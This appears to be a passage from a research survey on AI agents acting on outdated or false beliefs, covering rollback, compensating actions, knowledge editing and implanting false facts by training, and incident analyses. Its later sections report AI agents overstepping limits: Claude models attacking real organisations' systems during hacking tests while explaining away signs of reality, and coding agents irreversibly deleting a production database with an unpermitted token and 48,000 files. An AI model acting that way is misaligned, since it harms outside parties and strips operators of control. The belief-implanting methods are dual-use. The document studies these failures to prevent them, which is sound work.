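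The experiment used 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, the benchmark reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state. The table shows the results with the full AgentRewind and with one part removed at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
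| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No account of the failed attempt | 51.2% |

When the system restored the context but not the files, the agent did worse than one that never rewound. This fits the Salesforce result, since here too the history no longer showed changes that were still in place.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a program library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed ones that it had to leave unchanged. In all three runs compared, the agent chose a wrong setting that overwrote the malformed files or otherwise failed to finish:

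- The agent that carried on recreated the six files, but their contents didn't match the originals.
- The agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the library each time, and it failed in 26 attempts.
- The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before cataloguing, kept its repairs and completed the task with the right setting.

Starting from 50 states in which an agent had failed repeatedly, AgentRewind rescued only 30%, compared with 8% for carrying on. In the benchmark, the agent also received a message that something was wrong. An agent that has acted on an outdated belief may receive no such message, and would then have no reason to rewind.

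A rollback can make an agent's beliefs outdated. Suppose an agent in a simulated house takes a key from a drawer and later rolls back to before it did so. It is still useful to remember that the key was in the drawer, but the agent no longer has it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore keep reusable facts, past milestones and the reasons for the last failure, but leave out the agent's current state. They record each failure with the conditions under which it happened and generalise only when several attempts support it. This could prevent rules like the one that led an island agent to give up stacking blocks.

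On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated experiments, DeepSeek-V3 completed 70.5% of tasks when it kept these lessons without rolling back and 69.4% when it rolled back without keeping them. It completed 76.8% when it did both.

### Limits of rollback

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace and can't undo a payment or a sent message. Rolling back the agent's context past such an action creates a new mismatch, because the history no longer includes a payment that has gone through. The agent may then pay again, just as Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote rows after a receipt falsely reported failure. *ACRFence* (2026) addresses this with a log of irreversible actions that survives the rollback. If the agent repeats a logged request, the system returns the earlier response instead of carrying out the request again. If the new request differs, for example in the recipient, the system blocks it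 until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

Restoring an old copy can also destroy other people's work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that someone else had changed afterwards. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased the later change. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it kept the later change but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for review when they overlapped.

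Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The last condition makes exact restoration impossible after any disclosure of information. For example, people who read a public message still know what they learned from it after it is deleted.

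### Compensating actions

When an exact undo is impossible, an agent may be able to take another action that offsets the damage, such as cancelling a booking. Database researchers call a series of steps with a compensating action for each one a saga. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply this to agents. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, but no car is available. RAC works as follows:

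1. It logs every tool call, including details such as confirmation numbers.
2. When a call fails, it tries again if the fault looks temporary, and then looks for an alternative.
3. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse and compensates each step, cancelling the hotel and then the flight.
4. It adds an account of the failure and the cancellations to the agent's context, so that the history matches the world.

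The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A program runs the procedure, although a language model may have to identify which tool undoes each action.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed and the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. But RAC failed all three runs with GPT-5.4, so these results are little evidence of how reliable RAC is.

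An agent can also compensate too much. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a modified version of SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensations in advance. In a test without limits on planning, this version kept replanning after an unexpected fault and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. Each could have cost money if the bookings had been real.

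If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. That assumption would be wrong for a tool that sends emails, and the agent could continue as if nothing were left to repair. *Task-State Governance* (2026) instead proposes marking effects that the system can't compensate, so that an undo never looks complete when it isn't. Even a successful compensation may not undo every effect. A cancellation message can correct a wrong notification, but some people may already have acted on the original.

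These tests mostly begin with a tool reporting a failure. But an order sent to an outdated address produces no error, because the shop accepts the address and charges the card. RAC would start a cancellation only if a separate check detected the mistake. Current benchmarks seldom cover this case. According to Ding and colleagues, AppWorld and τ-bench (a set of simulated customer service tasks) measure whether an action was correct, but not whether an agent could trace and undo a wrong one.

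### Finding and telling those who relied on the error

By the time anyone notices a mistake, other decisions may depend on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. Often, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) measured how far a repair has to follow the dependencies between decisions. In one type of simulated task, an agent chooses a supplier, and the budget, the approval and the reminders depend on that choice. After a fact changed, the repair used a graph of what each decision depended on to find the affected ones. The plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right.

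| Decisions reviewed | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that used the changed fact directly | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Those and everything that depended on them | 88.3% | 70.8% |

Recomputing every decision from current facts gave correct plans at least 99% of the time in the main experiment. The graph often failed because it recorded only what the agent had read. An agent that found supplier A acceptable might never have looked at B and C, so the graph had no link to them when A became unsuitable. Giving the program that built the graph a list of all available records raised GPT-6.1 Sol to 100% on new tasks, but GPT-6 Luna reached only 84.8%. The graph saved at most 4% compared with recomputing everything, so redoing the whole plan is safer for small plans like these.

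Tracing matters more when an agent can't start again. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* tested repairs in 150 cases. Deleting all the memories the agent had retrieved led to a correct new answer in 34.0% of cases, while following the faulty record's links and rerunning the affected steps did so in 85.3%. But when the agent answered the same question again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the recovered cases failed, as did 78.1% of those with outdated records. Rerunning almost the whole task reduced the overall failure rate to 7.1% but needed about four times as many model calls. A correct answer straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair will last.

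A system can repair only the conclusions it controls, so other agents and people have to learn of the error from a message, and they may not act on it fully. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a loan review in which agents received an amendment but sometimes failed to make required updates to records or instructions. In another case, an agent reported a bank's decision correctly but gave staff instructions that allowed a larger fee waiver than the bank had approved.

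A correction should therefore include what to do as well as what has changed. After the force push, the agent could tell everyone who had fetched the branch which commits were missing, when they were restored, and what to do with work based on the damaged version. It could then check the branch again, because a colleague who missed the message might push the damaged history back.

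## Experiments on correcting beliefs stored in a model's weights

Correcting an agent's notes does not change the language model that reads them. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, and its weights stay the same until someone trains or edits it again. If the developers of a software library remove a function after that date, the model may keep writing code that calls it.

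A model can also have outdated beliefs about things that changed before its cutoff, because its training text spans many years and can contain both a fact and its replacement. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. The models did worse on functions that developers had added, removed or modified than on unchanged ones. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.4 on the others, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.8 and 78.5. The gap was widest for the latest versions, but how close a version was to a model's cutoff did not explain the pattern.

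### Outdated versions in new code

A coding agent can look up documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model may write hundreds of function calls in one pass and consults documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. An outdated belief doesn't show up as a gap, and the outdated function often still runs. Agents check more often when the task itself indicates that something has changed. In *Update from Hell* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 inspected the installed library in 151 to 178 of 203 upgrade tasks, depending on the software that ran the model. They read release notes or similar documentation in only 18 to 97.

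Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often agents choose outdated dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on. Each of their 60 tasks asked for a feature without mentioning a package or version. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent chose a version other than the latest.

| Source of the package | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
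| GitHub Actions (automated workflows) | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go | 10% | 13% |
| npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python) | 0% | 0% |
| All | 29% | 39% |

The agents did well where a standard command fetches the latest version. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote versions from memory, such as version 4 of a component whose latest release was 7.0.1. For Maven packages, Opus queried the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. Even after finding the latest release of a database connector, DeepSeek once chose an older one "for predictability".

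These figures count old versions and don't measure harm. Some of the choices were also deliberate. For example, both agents picked an old release of the language Kotlin for a project that had to work with Java 7. Agents rarely add dependencies in practice, and *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found new ones in only 1.3% of their pull requests. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), 2.46% of agents' dependency decisions introduced a version with a known vulnerability, a higher rate than for people, but this comparison doesn't show that outdated beliefs were the cause.

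### Supplying the current fact

The simplest correction puts the current fact in the model's context. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks each package version in a file against the package registry before the agent can save the file. If a version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and names the latest one. With YUL, Opus ended on the latest version in 39 of the 42 cases where it had first chosen an outdated one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. YUL checks every new attempt, so an agent can't ignore the correction. But the latest version isn't always the right one, and in one of its three failures Opus deliberately chose an older, compatible release.

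Using a changed function correctly takes more information than copying a version number. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 changes made to Python libraries after the models' cutoffs.

| Information in the context | Code that used the update at least partly | Share of that code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
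| Description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Asking the models to reason first and then check their code raised the last figure to about 74%. Old beliefs explain only some of the remaining failures. When models still ignored an update, they used only the old function in 16.4% of cases and more often left out what the update required. All 11 models had cutoffs before December 2023, so current models may do considerably better.

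Cipollone and colleagues found that stating the library's version in the prompt didn't improve accuracy. A version number helps only if the model knows what changed in that version. A description of the function's purpose raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but it also told the model which function the programmer wanted, so this gain doesn't measure how well documentation corrects an outdated belief.

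### When the model falls back on what it learned

Models usually follow a plausible statement in their context even if it contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of the five models tested did so at least 94% of the time when nothing else prompted them to recall the learned fact.

*Task Matters* (2025) found that models return to the learned fact more often when the supplied one seems implausible. This is a particular problem for outdated beliefs, because an outdated belief can make the truth look implausible. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's correction was a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the text an agent reads. In one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". In others it checked GitHub's official records and accepted the correction.

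Opus received the same corrections and voiced no suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around each model. Claude Code instructs its model to treat such messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode, which ran DeepSeek, presented them as an error from the file-writing tool. Agents should be wary of instructions in a tool's output, so a correction needs a source that the agent can recognise or check.

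Facts that change over time may be the hardest to correct through context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change was the strongest and most consistent predictor that context would fail to change a model's answer, better than how well known the fact was.

Instructions also don't fully control whether a model uses the context or its training. *Task Matters* found that models told to use only one still drew on the other.

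### How ROME edits a fact

Knowledge editing changes selected weights, so the agent doesn't need to read the correction each time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They scrambled the model's representation of the words "Space Needle", then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". Components in the middle layers mattered most when the model was processing the last word or word fragment of the subject's name.

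ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these components as a lookup table. The matrix turns a key k, a list of numbers representing the subject, into a value v, which carries information about it, so that Wk ≈ v. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the model on several texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the resulting keys to get k\*.
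2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible.
3. It replaces W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits how much the edit disturbs other facts. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the edited matrix returns the new value. A later method, MEMIT, can edit many facts at once by changing several layers.

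On one standard test with GPT-2 XL, a small early model, ROME produced the new answer to 99.8% of direct questions.

### Whether an edit reaches the consequences

Changing one fact should usually change others. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 edits to test whether related facts changed too. The editing methods changed the target fact but often failed to change the facts that followed from it. Stating the new fact in the model's context instead of editing the weights worked better, but was still far from perfect. A truth maintenance system could find the affected beliefs by following recorded justifications, but a model's weights contain no explicit record of justifications.

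Newer models have the same difficulty. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B realistic updates, such as a company appointing a new chief executive. The table shows how often the model answered correctly without writing out its reasoning.

| Method | New fact, reworded question | Question that depends on the new fact | Related facts that should not change |
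|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% | 76.3% |
| MEMIT | 61.7% | 3.6% | 80.7% |
| AlphaEdit, a newer editing method | 63.2% | 4.3% | 85.9% |
| Training on answers about the new fact | 100% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| Gao and colleagues' training method | 99.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% |

Gao and colleagues' method starts from a short background story about the change. The model then writes questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step, such as what slogan is used by the company that the new executive leads. One copy of the model answers with the story in its context, and a second copy is trained to give the same answers, mostly without the story. This trains the second copy to use the fact as well as recall it.

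Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, offer an explanation for the failures of ROME and MEMIT. They trained a single mask that switches off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. On edits not used to train it, the mask made the model prefer the original fact again in 68 to 82% of cases. The old fact must therefore have survived the edit. They conclude that an edit drowns out the old fact by sending an unusually strong signal to later layers.

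*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models can also give the new answer when the question is negated, which makes that answer wrong. This suggests that some edits attach an answer to certain words without changing the underlying belief stored in the model.

Suppressing an outdated function is not enough to correct a model's code, because the model may then use another wrong one. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) proposes CURE, a method that discourages the old function and promotes its replacement in the same training.

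### Training on documents that state the new fact

A third method trains the model on many documents that present the new fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit by implanting 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with ordinary web pages to stop the trained model from bringing up the fact in unrelated answers.

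One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the belief affected the model's work, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually acted on the implanted facts, except the most absurd ones. AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of task.

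When challenged in a debate or told to reason from first principles, prompted models often gave up the belief, while trained models mostly kept it. Longer reasoning made little difference. But a trained model could still act on a belief that it rejected elsewhere. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A developer who only asks a model what it believes could therefore misjudge what it will do.

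Real updates are usually plausible, so they should be easier to implant than an absurd law of physics. But a correction's resistance to challenge becomes a drawback once the correction is outdated. The method also does not protect against errors in the documents, since changing how credible the people and institutions in them appeared did not affect what the model learned.

Training a model on a claim doesn't always change the behaviour it was meant to change. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 training documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to reward hack from misbehaving more widely, but they failed. The claim was a judgment about conduct, so this result may be weak evidence about correcting beliefs about software versions or addresses.

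Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to treat anything inside a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. Training on 10,000 facts raised the share of answers that treated tagged facts this way from 9% to 86%, measured on simple questions about facts not used in training. These beliefs held up less well when challenged than beliefs produced by training on a single fact.

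Their measure counts an answer as a failure if the model names the prompt as its source. This suits their purpose of testing how models behave when they believe something false, but an agent that needs to justify its actions should name its source. The untrained model almost always did so when it accepted a tagged fact, which would help a user trace an error.

### Damage to other knowledge

Editing one fact can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. On average, a single ROME edit raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 7.43 to 8.07 in the newer Qwen2.5. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL's perplexity at 17.9 even after making 1,000 edits at once.

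Edits made one after another are riskier. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first edited fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% after five edits. But in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models edited repeatedly with MEMIT scored zero on tests of factual recall and mathematics, whereas those edited with AlphaEdit kept most of their abilities after 100 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) tested up to 20,000 edits, by which point AlphaEdit and other existing methods often lost earlier corrections or produced garbled output. HiEdit's own method, which chooses different layers for different facts, performed much better. In *UniEdit* (2025), the most robust methods stored edits separately and retrieved them when needed, much as an external memory store does.

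Document training has side effects that ordinary benchmarks can miss. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on three capability tests, but models trained on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites other studies in which such training damaged capabilities and made models' preferences less coherent.

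A correction to the weights can also remove a fact that someone still needs. Many projects use old versions of a library, where the old function is still correct. If an edit makes the model always choose the new function, it fixes an outdated belief for projects on the new version but creates a misapplied belief for projects on the old one. A note in the context can be limited to a specific project and version.

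### Cost, reversal and records of the change

| | Fact in the context | Edited weights | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Extra text to process whenever the model needs the fact | A small calculation for each fact, plus tests for side effects | Many documents and a training run |
| Reversal | Delete or replace the text | Restore the saved weights, or try to reverse the edit | Restore the earlier model or remove the added weights |
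| Record of the change | Readable text, with dates and a source if someone included them | Analysis of the weights may reveal what changed | May be undetectable without a training log |

Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per topic to generate documents with one model, and estimate that a cheaper model would cost $16. Neither figure includes training. Their method stores what the model learns in a small set of additional weights. Removing this set restores the original model, but if the set holds several corrections, they are all lost.

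An investigator can sometimes detect and reverse an edit without the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred the answer an edit had inserted from the edited weights with up to 99% accuracy, and reversed up to 94% of edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) covers how to reverse chosen edits while keeping the rest.

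Facts implanted by training on documents can be harder to detect. Slocum and colleagues trained detectors to use a model's internal activity to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The detectors caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. Plausible recent facts are also the kind that developers would most often want to add.

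Even a successful detector doesn't show when a fact was true or when someone changed the weights. To find out what a model had learned by the time it acted, an investigator needs a dated log of each correction and the model version that contains it. The agent's log must also record which version was used for each action.

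## What incidents and logs of deployed agents show

In the experiments, researchers knew which belief was wrong because they had planted it or changed the agent's environment. When an agent does damage outside an experiment, someone has to work out afterwards what it believed and whether that belief led to the harm. There is little such evidence so far, and most of it comes from one small audit of coding sessions, one AI company's investigation of its own tests, and accounts by people who lost data.

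### Old information in 100 coding sessions

Before they built StateWise, Peng and colleagues sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, and had a language model search them for candidate failure chains. Each chain needed four parts: a fact from earlier in the work, a later action that relied on it, evidence that the fact no longer applied, and a visible consequence (a failed task, a correction by the user or an unsafe change).

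The model proposed 60 chains. Peng and colleagues then did a fairly basic check of the passages it had cited and the order of events, and kept 40. The model's own count would therefore have been misleading.

The check can detect a passage that doesn't support the claim, or events in the wrong order, but it can't show that the old fact caused the consequence. Showing that would require running the agent again with the correct fact. Peng and colleagues made this comparison in their benchmark but not in the audit.

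The audit is better evidence that the pattern occurs in real projects, without an attacker, than of how often it occurs. The 40 cases are chains, and one session can contain several, so the figure doesn't mean that outdated information does harm in 40% of sessions. Some chains ended with a correction by the user, which may have come before any damage was done. The model may also have missed chains, and the audit doesn't estimate how many. The sessions come mainly from one family of agents, and Peng and colleagues recommend that independent human annotators repeat the work.

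### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a much more detailed record in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The incidents damaged those systems, but they are weak evidence about ordinary use because the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

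Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. The instructions didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

The information the models were given about internet access was false from the start. The information about the simulation was true of the machines built for the exercise, but a model misapplied it by extending it to the internet beyond those machines.

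| Model | What it took to be true | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed copy, and nearby machines were other contestants' targets | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
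| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its budget |

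Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and the table describes the most aggressive one. Only one of the four incidents ended because the model changed its mind. Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, a public registry, which removed it within an hour and so limited how many systems installed it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the two organisations Anthropic had made contact with by then had not noticed the intrusions.

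### Signs that the models explained away

Early on, Mythos 5 suspected that the registry was real. It wrote that the registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and not okay. One step later it decided that the registry was probably simulated. In its July account, Anthropic says this was partly because the model didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and because the systems' clocks showed 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. A model trained mostly on older text may find the current year implausible, much as DeepSeek doubted a version number from after its training.

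Anthropic tested whether the model could have read the signs correctly. It showed each tool result from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its steps. It attributed the results to the simulation in 72% of steps and ignored the question in 27%.

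The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question and hadn't been working on the exercise. It was also reasonable for Mythos 5 to discount some signs that it was on the real internet, since designers of these exercises add realistic details and Anthropic had told it that everything was simulated. Suppose it was 99% sure of this, and each sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs were independent, seven of them would bring the probability of a simulation below one half. They weren't fully independent, since a designer who fakes one detail may fake others, but the model had almost 1,900 steps in which to encounter more. It also interpreted new signs to fit its belief instead of testing it. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

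Mythos 5's stated view changed during the run. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. That share was about 15% by step 250 and close to zero when the model published the package. It jumped back to about 40% after the system condensed the history for the second time. The share had fallen after the first condensation, so shortening an agent's history can move its stated beliefs in either direction.

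The internal research model made more effort to find out whether the internet was real. It ran experiments after losing its assigned target, which the test environment had shut down after 24 hours. It classed 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece classed 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. The experiments didn't prevent the error because the model held evidence for a real internet to a higher standard than evidence against it.

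### What changed the models' actions

Because Anthropic had the full transcripts, it could test whether the models would have acted differently if their beliefs had been correct. It changed what a model had read or written at chosen points in a transcript, then let the model continue from there.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It carried on about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays |
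| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It stopped in 100% of replays, compared with 5.5% without any change |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
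| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real. Its actions depended on the false belief that it had permission, which it hardly ever questioned during the run. Asking the testers about permission would have exposed the error, but checking whether the company was real would not have.

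Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. With the stronger signs, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead as often as before. It may have needed to be nearly certain before it would stop, or its theory that it was in a simulation may not have driven its actions. Neither explanation would excuse it. When Anthropic asked one copy for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. At that probability, a reliable check is worthwhile whenever the possible harm outweighs the effort of checking by more than 20 to 1, as it easily does in an attack on strangers' computers. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

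Corrections also lost their effect quickly. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps after reading it. The reminder was still in the context, so this is a different problem from the outdated notes that StateWise repairs in a memory store.

Some of the harm might have been avoided without correcting any belief. In one set of replays, Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an exercise that it could no longer complete, with no penalty for using it. When replayed from the point where it had lost its target, the model gave up within four steps every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before its run ended, but its command for doing so didn't work.

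This kind of behaviour doesn't require a false belief about internet access either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in tests where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

### A company database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the company's live database. In the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. The agent found a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at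 Railway, the company that hosted the service. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume. Looking up the volume's identifier or reading Railway's documentation before the deletion could have exposed the error. The deletion was irreversible and nobody had asked for it, so even a slow check would have been justified.

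The people involved held false beliefs too. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. PocketOS relied on backups that Railway stored in the same volume, although Railway states in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". If either belief had been correct, the agent's mistake would have done much less damage.

At first, the only available backup was three months old. Crane restored it and helped customers, who spent a weekend on emergency work, rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company recovered its data two days later.

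Correcting the agent's belief that the volume belonged only to staging would probably have saved the live database. This isn't certain, because nobody has published a replay in which the agent learns that the volume is shared. Even if the belief had been true, the deletion would have been unacceptable, because the agent didn't have permission and used a token meant for something else.

### 48,000 files behind a link

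There is less evidence for the second accident. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the report appeared in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. News sites in several languages repeated it, but their articles, like those about the Smart Band Rowan, aren't independent evidence.

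SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, Windows links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, so its clean-up followed them out of the test environment and into the live files. It could have checked whether each folder was a junction before deleting anything. *SafeCommit* recommends the same kind of check for a directory that may have become shared.

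It is less clear that the agent believed anything about the junctions. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the deletion to a script the agent had written, which didn't recognise junctions properly. The script treated every folder as an ordinary one, and the agent may never have considered that some were not. A memory system that searches for outdated records would find nothing to repair here, because the false assumption comes from something missing in the script.

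Little seems to have limited the loss. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* reports that the agent stopped work and admitted what it had done, but only after the files were gone. The deletion also damaged the project's local Git repository beyond recovery, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote copy. A copy on GitHub would have preserved every commit the developer had pushed there, regardless of what the agent believed about the folders.

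### What the published cases leave out

Incident reports describe failures but rarely record how many similar actions succeeded. Nobody has counted how often agents delete the right volume or clean up a test environment without touching anything else. Two accidental deletions therefore can't show whether such accidents happen once in a thousand attempts or once in ten million.

Anthropic's search doesn't show how often agents cause this kind of harm. Its first review covered 141,006 runs and missed one of the four incidents. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. Dividing the seven harmful runs by 481 million wouldn't give a useful rate, because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do this kind of harm. A useful rate would cover only runs in which the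 model could reach real systems, had wrong information about them and couldn't finish its task by permitted means, and Anthropic doesn't report how many such runs there were.

Its attempts to recreate the conditions produced very different figures. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in these runs another program was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation. The true rate in comparable real conditions could lie almost anywhere between these extremes.

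Near misses are even harder to find. If an agent guesses that a deletion is limited to staging and happens to be right, there is no damage to investigate. If GitHub rejects a force push, the only trace may be a line in a log. Ordinary safeguards might have turned parts of Anthropic's incidents into near misses too. A safety filter from Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Because near misses seldom become public, almost every case in the news involves checks that were missing or failed. Published incidents therefore can't be used to compare agents that check their beliefs with agents that don't.

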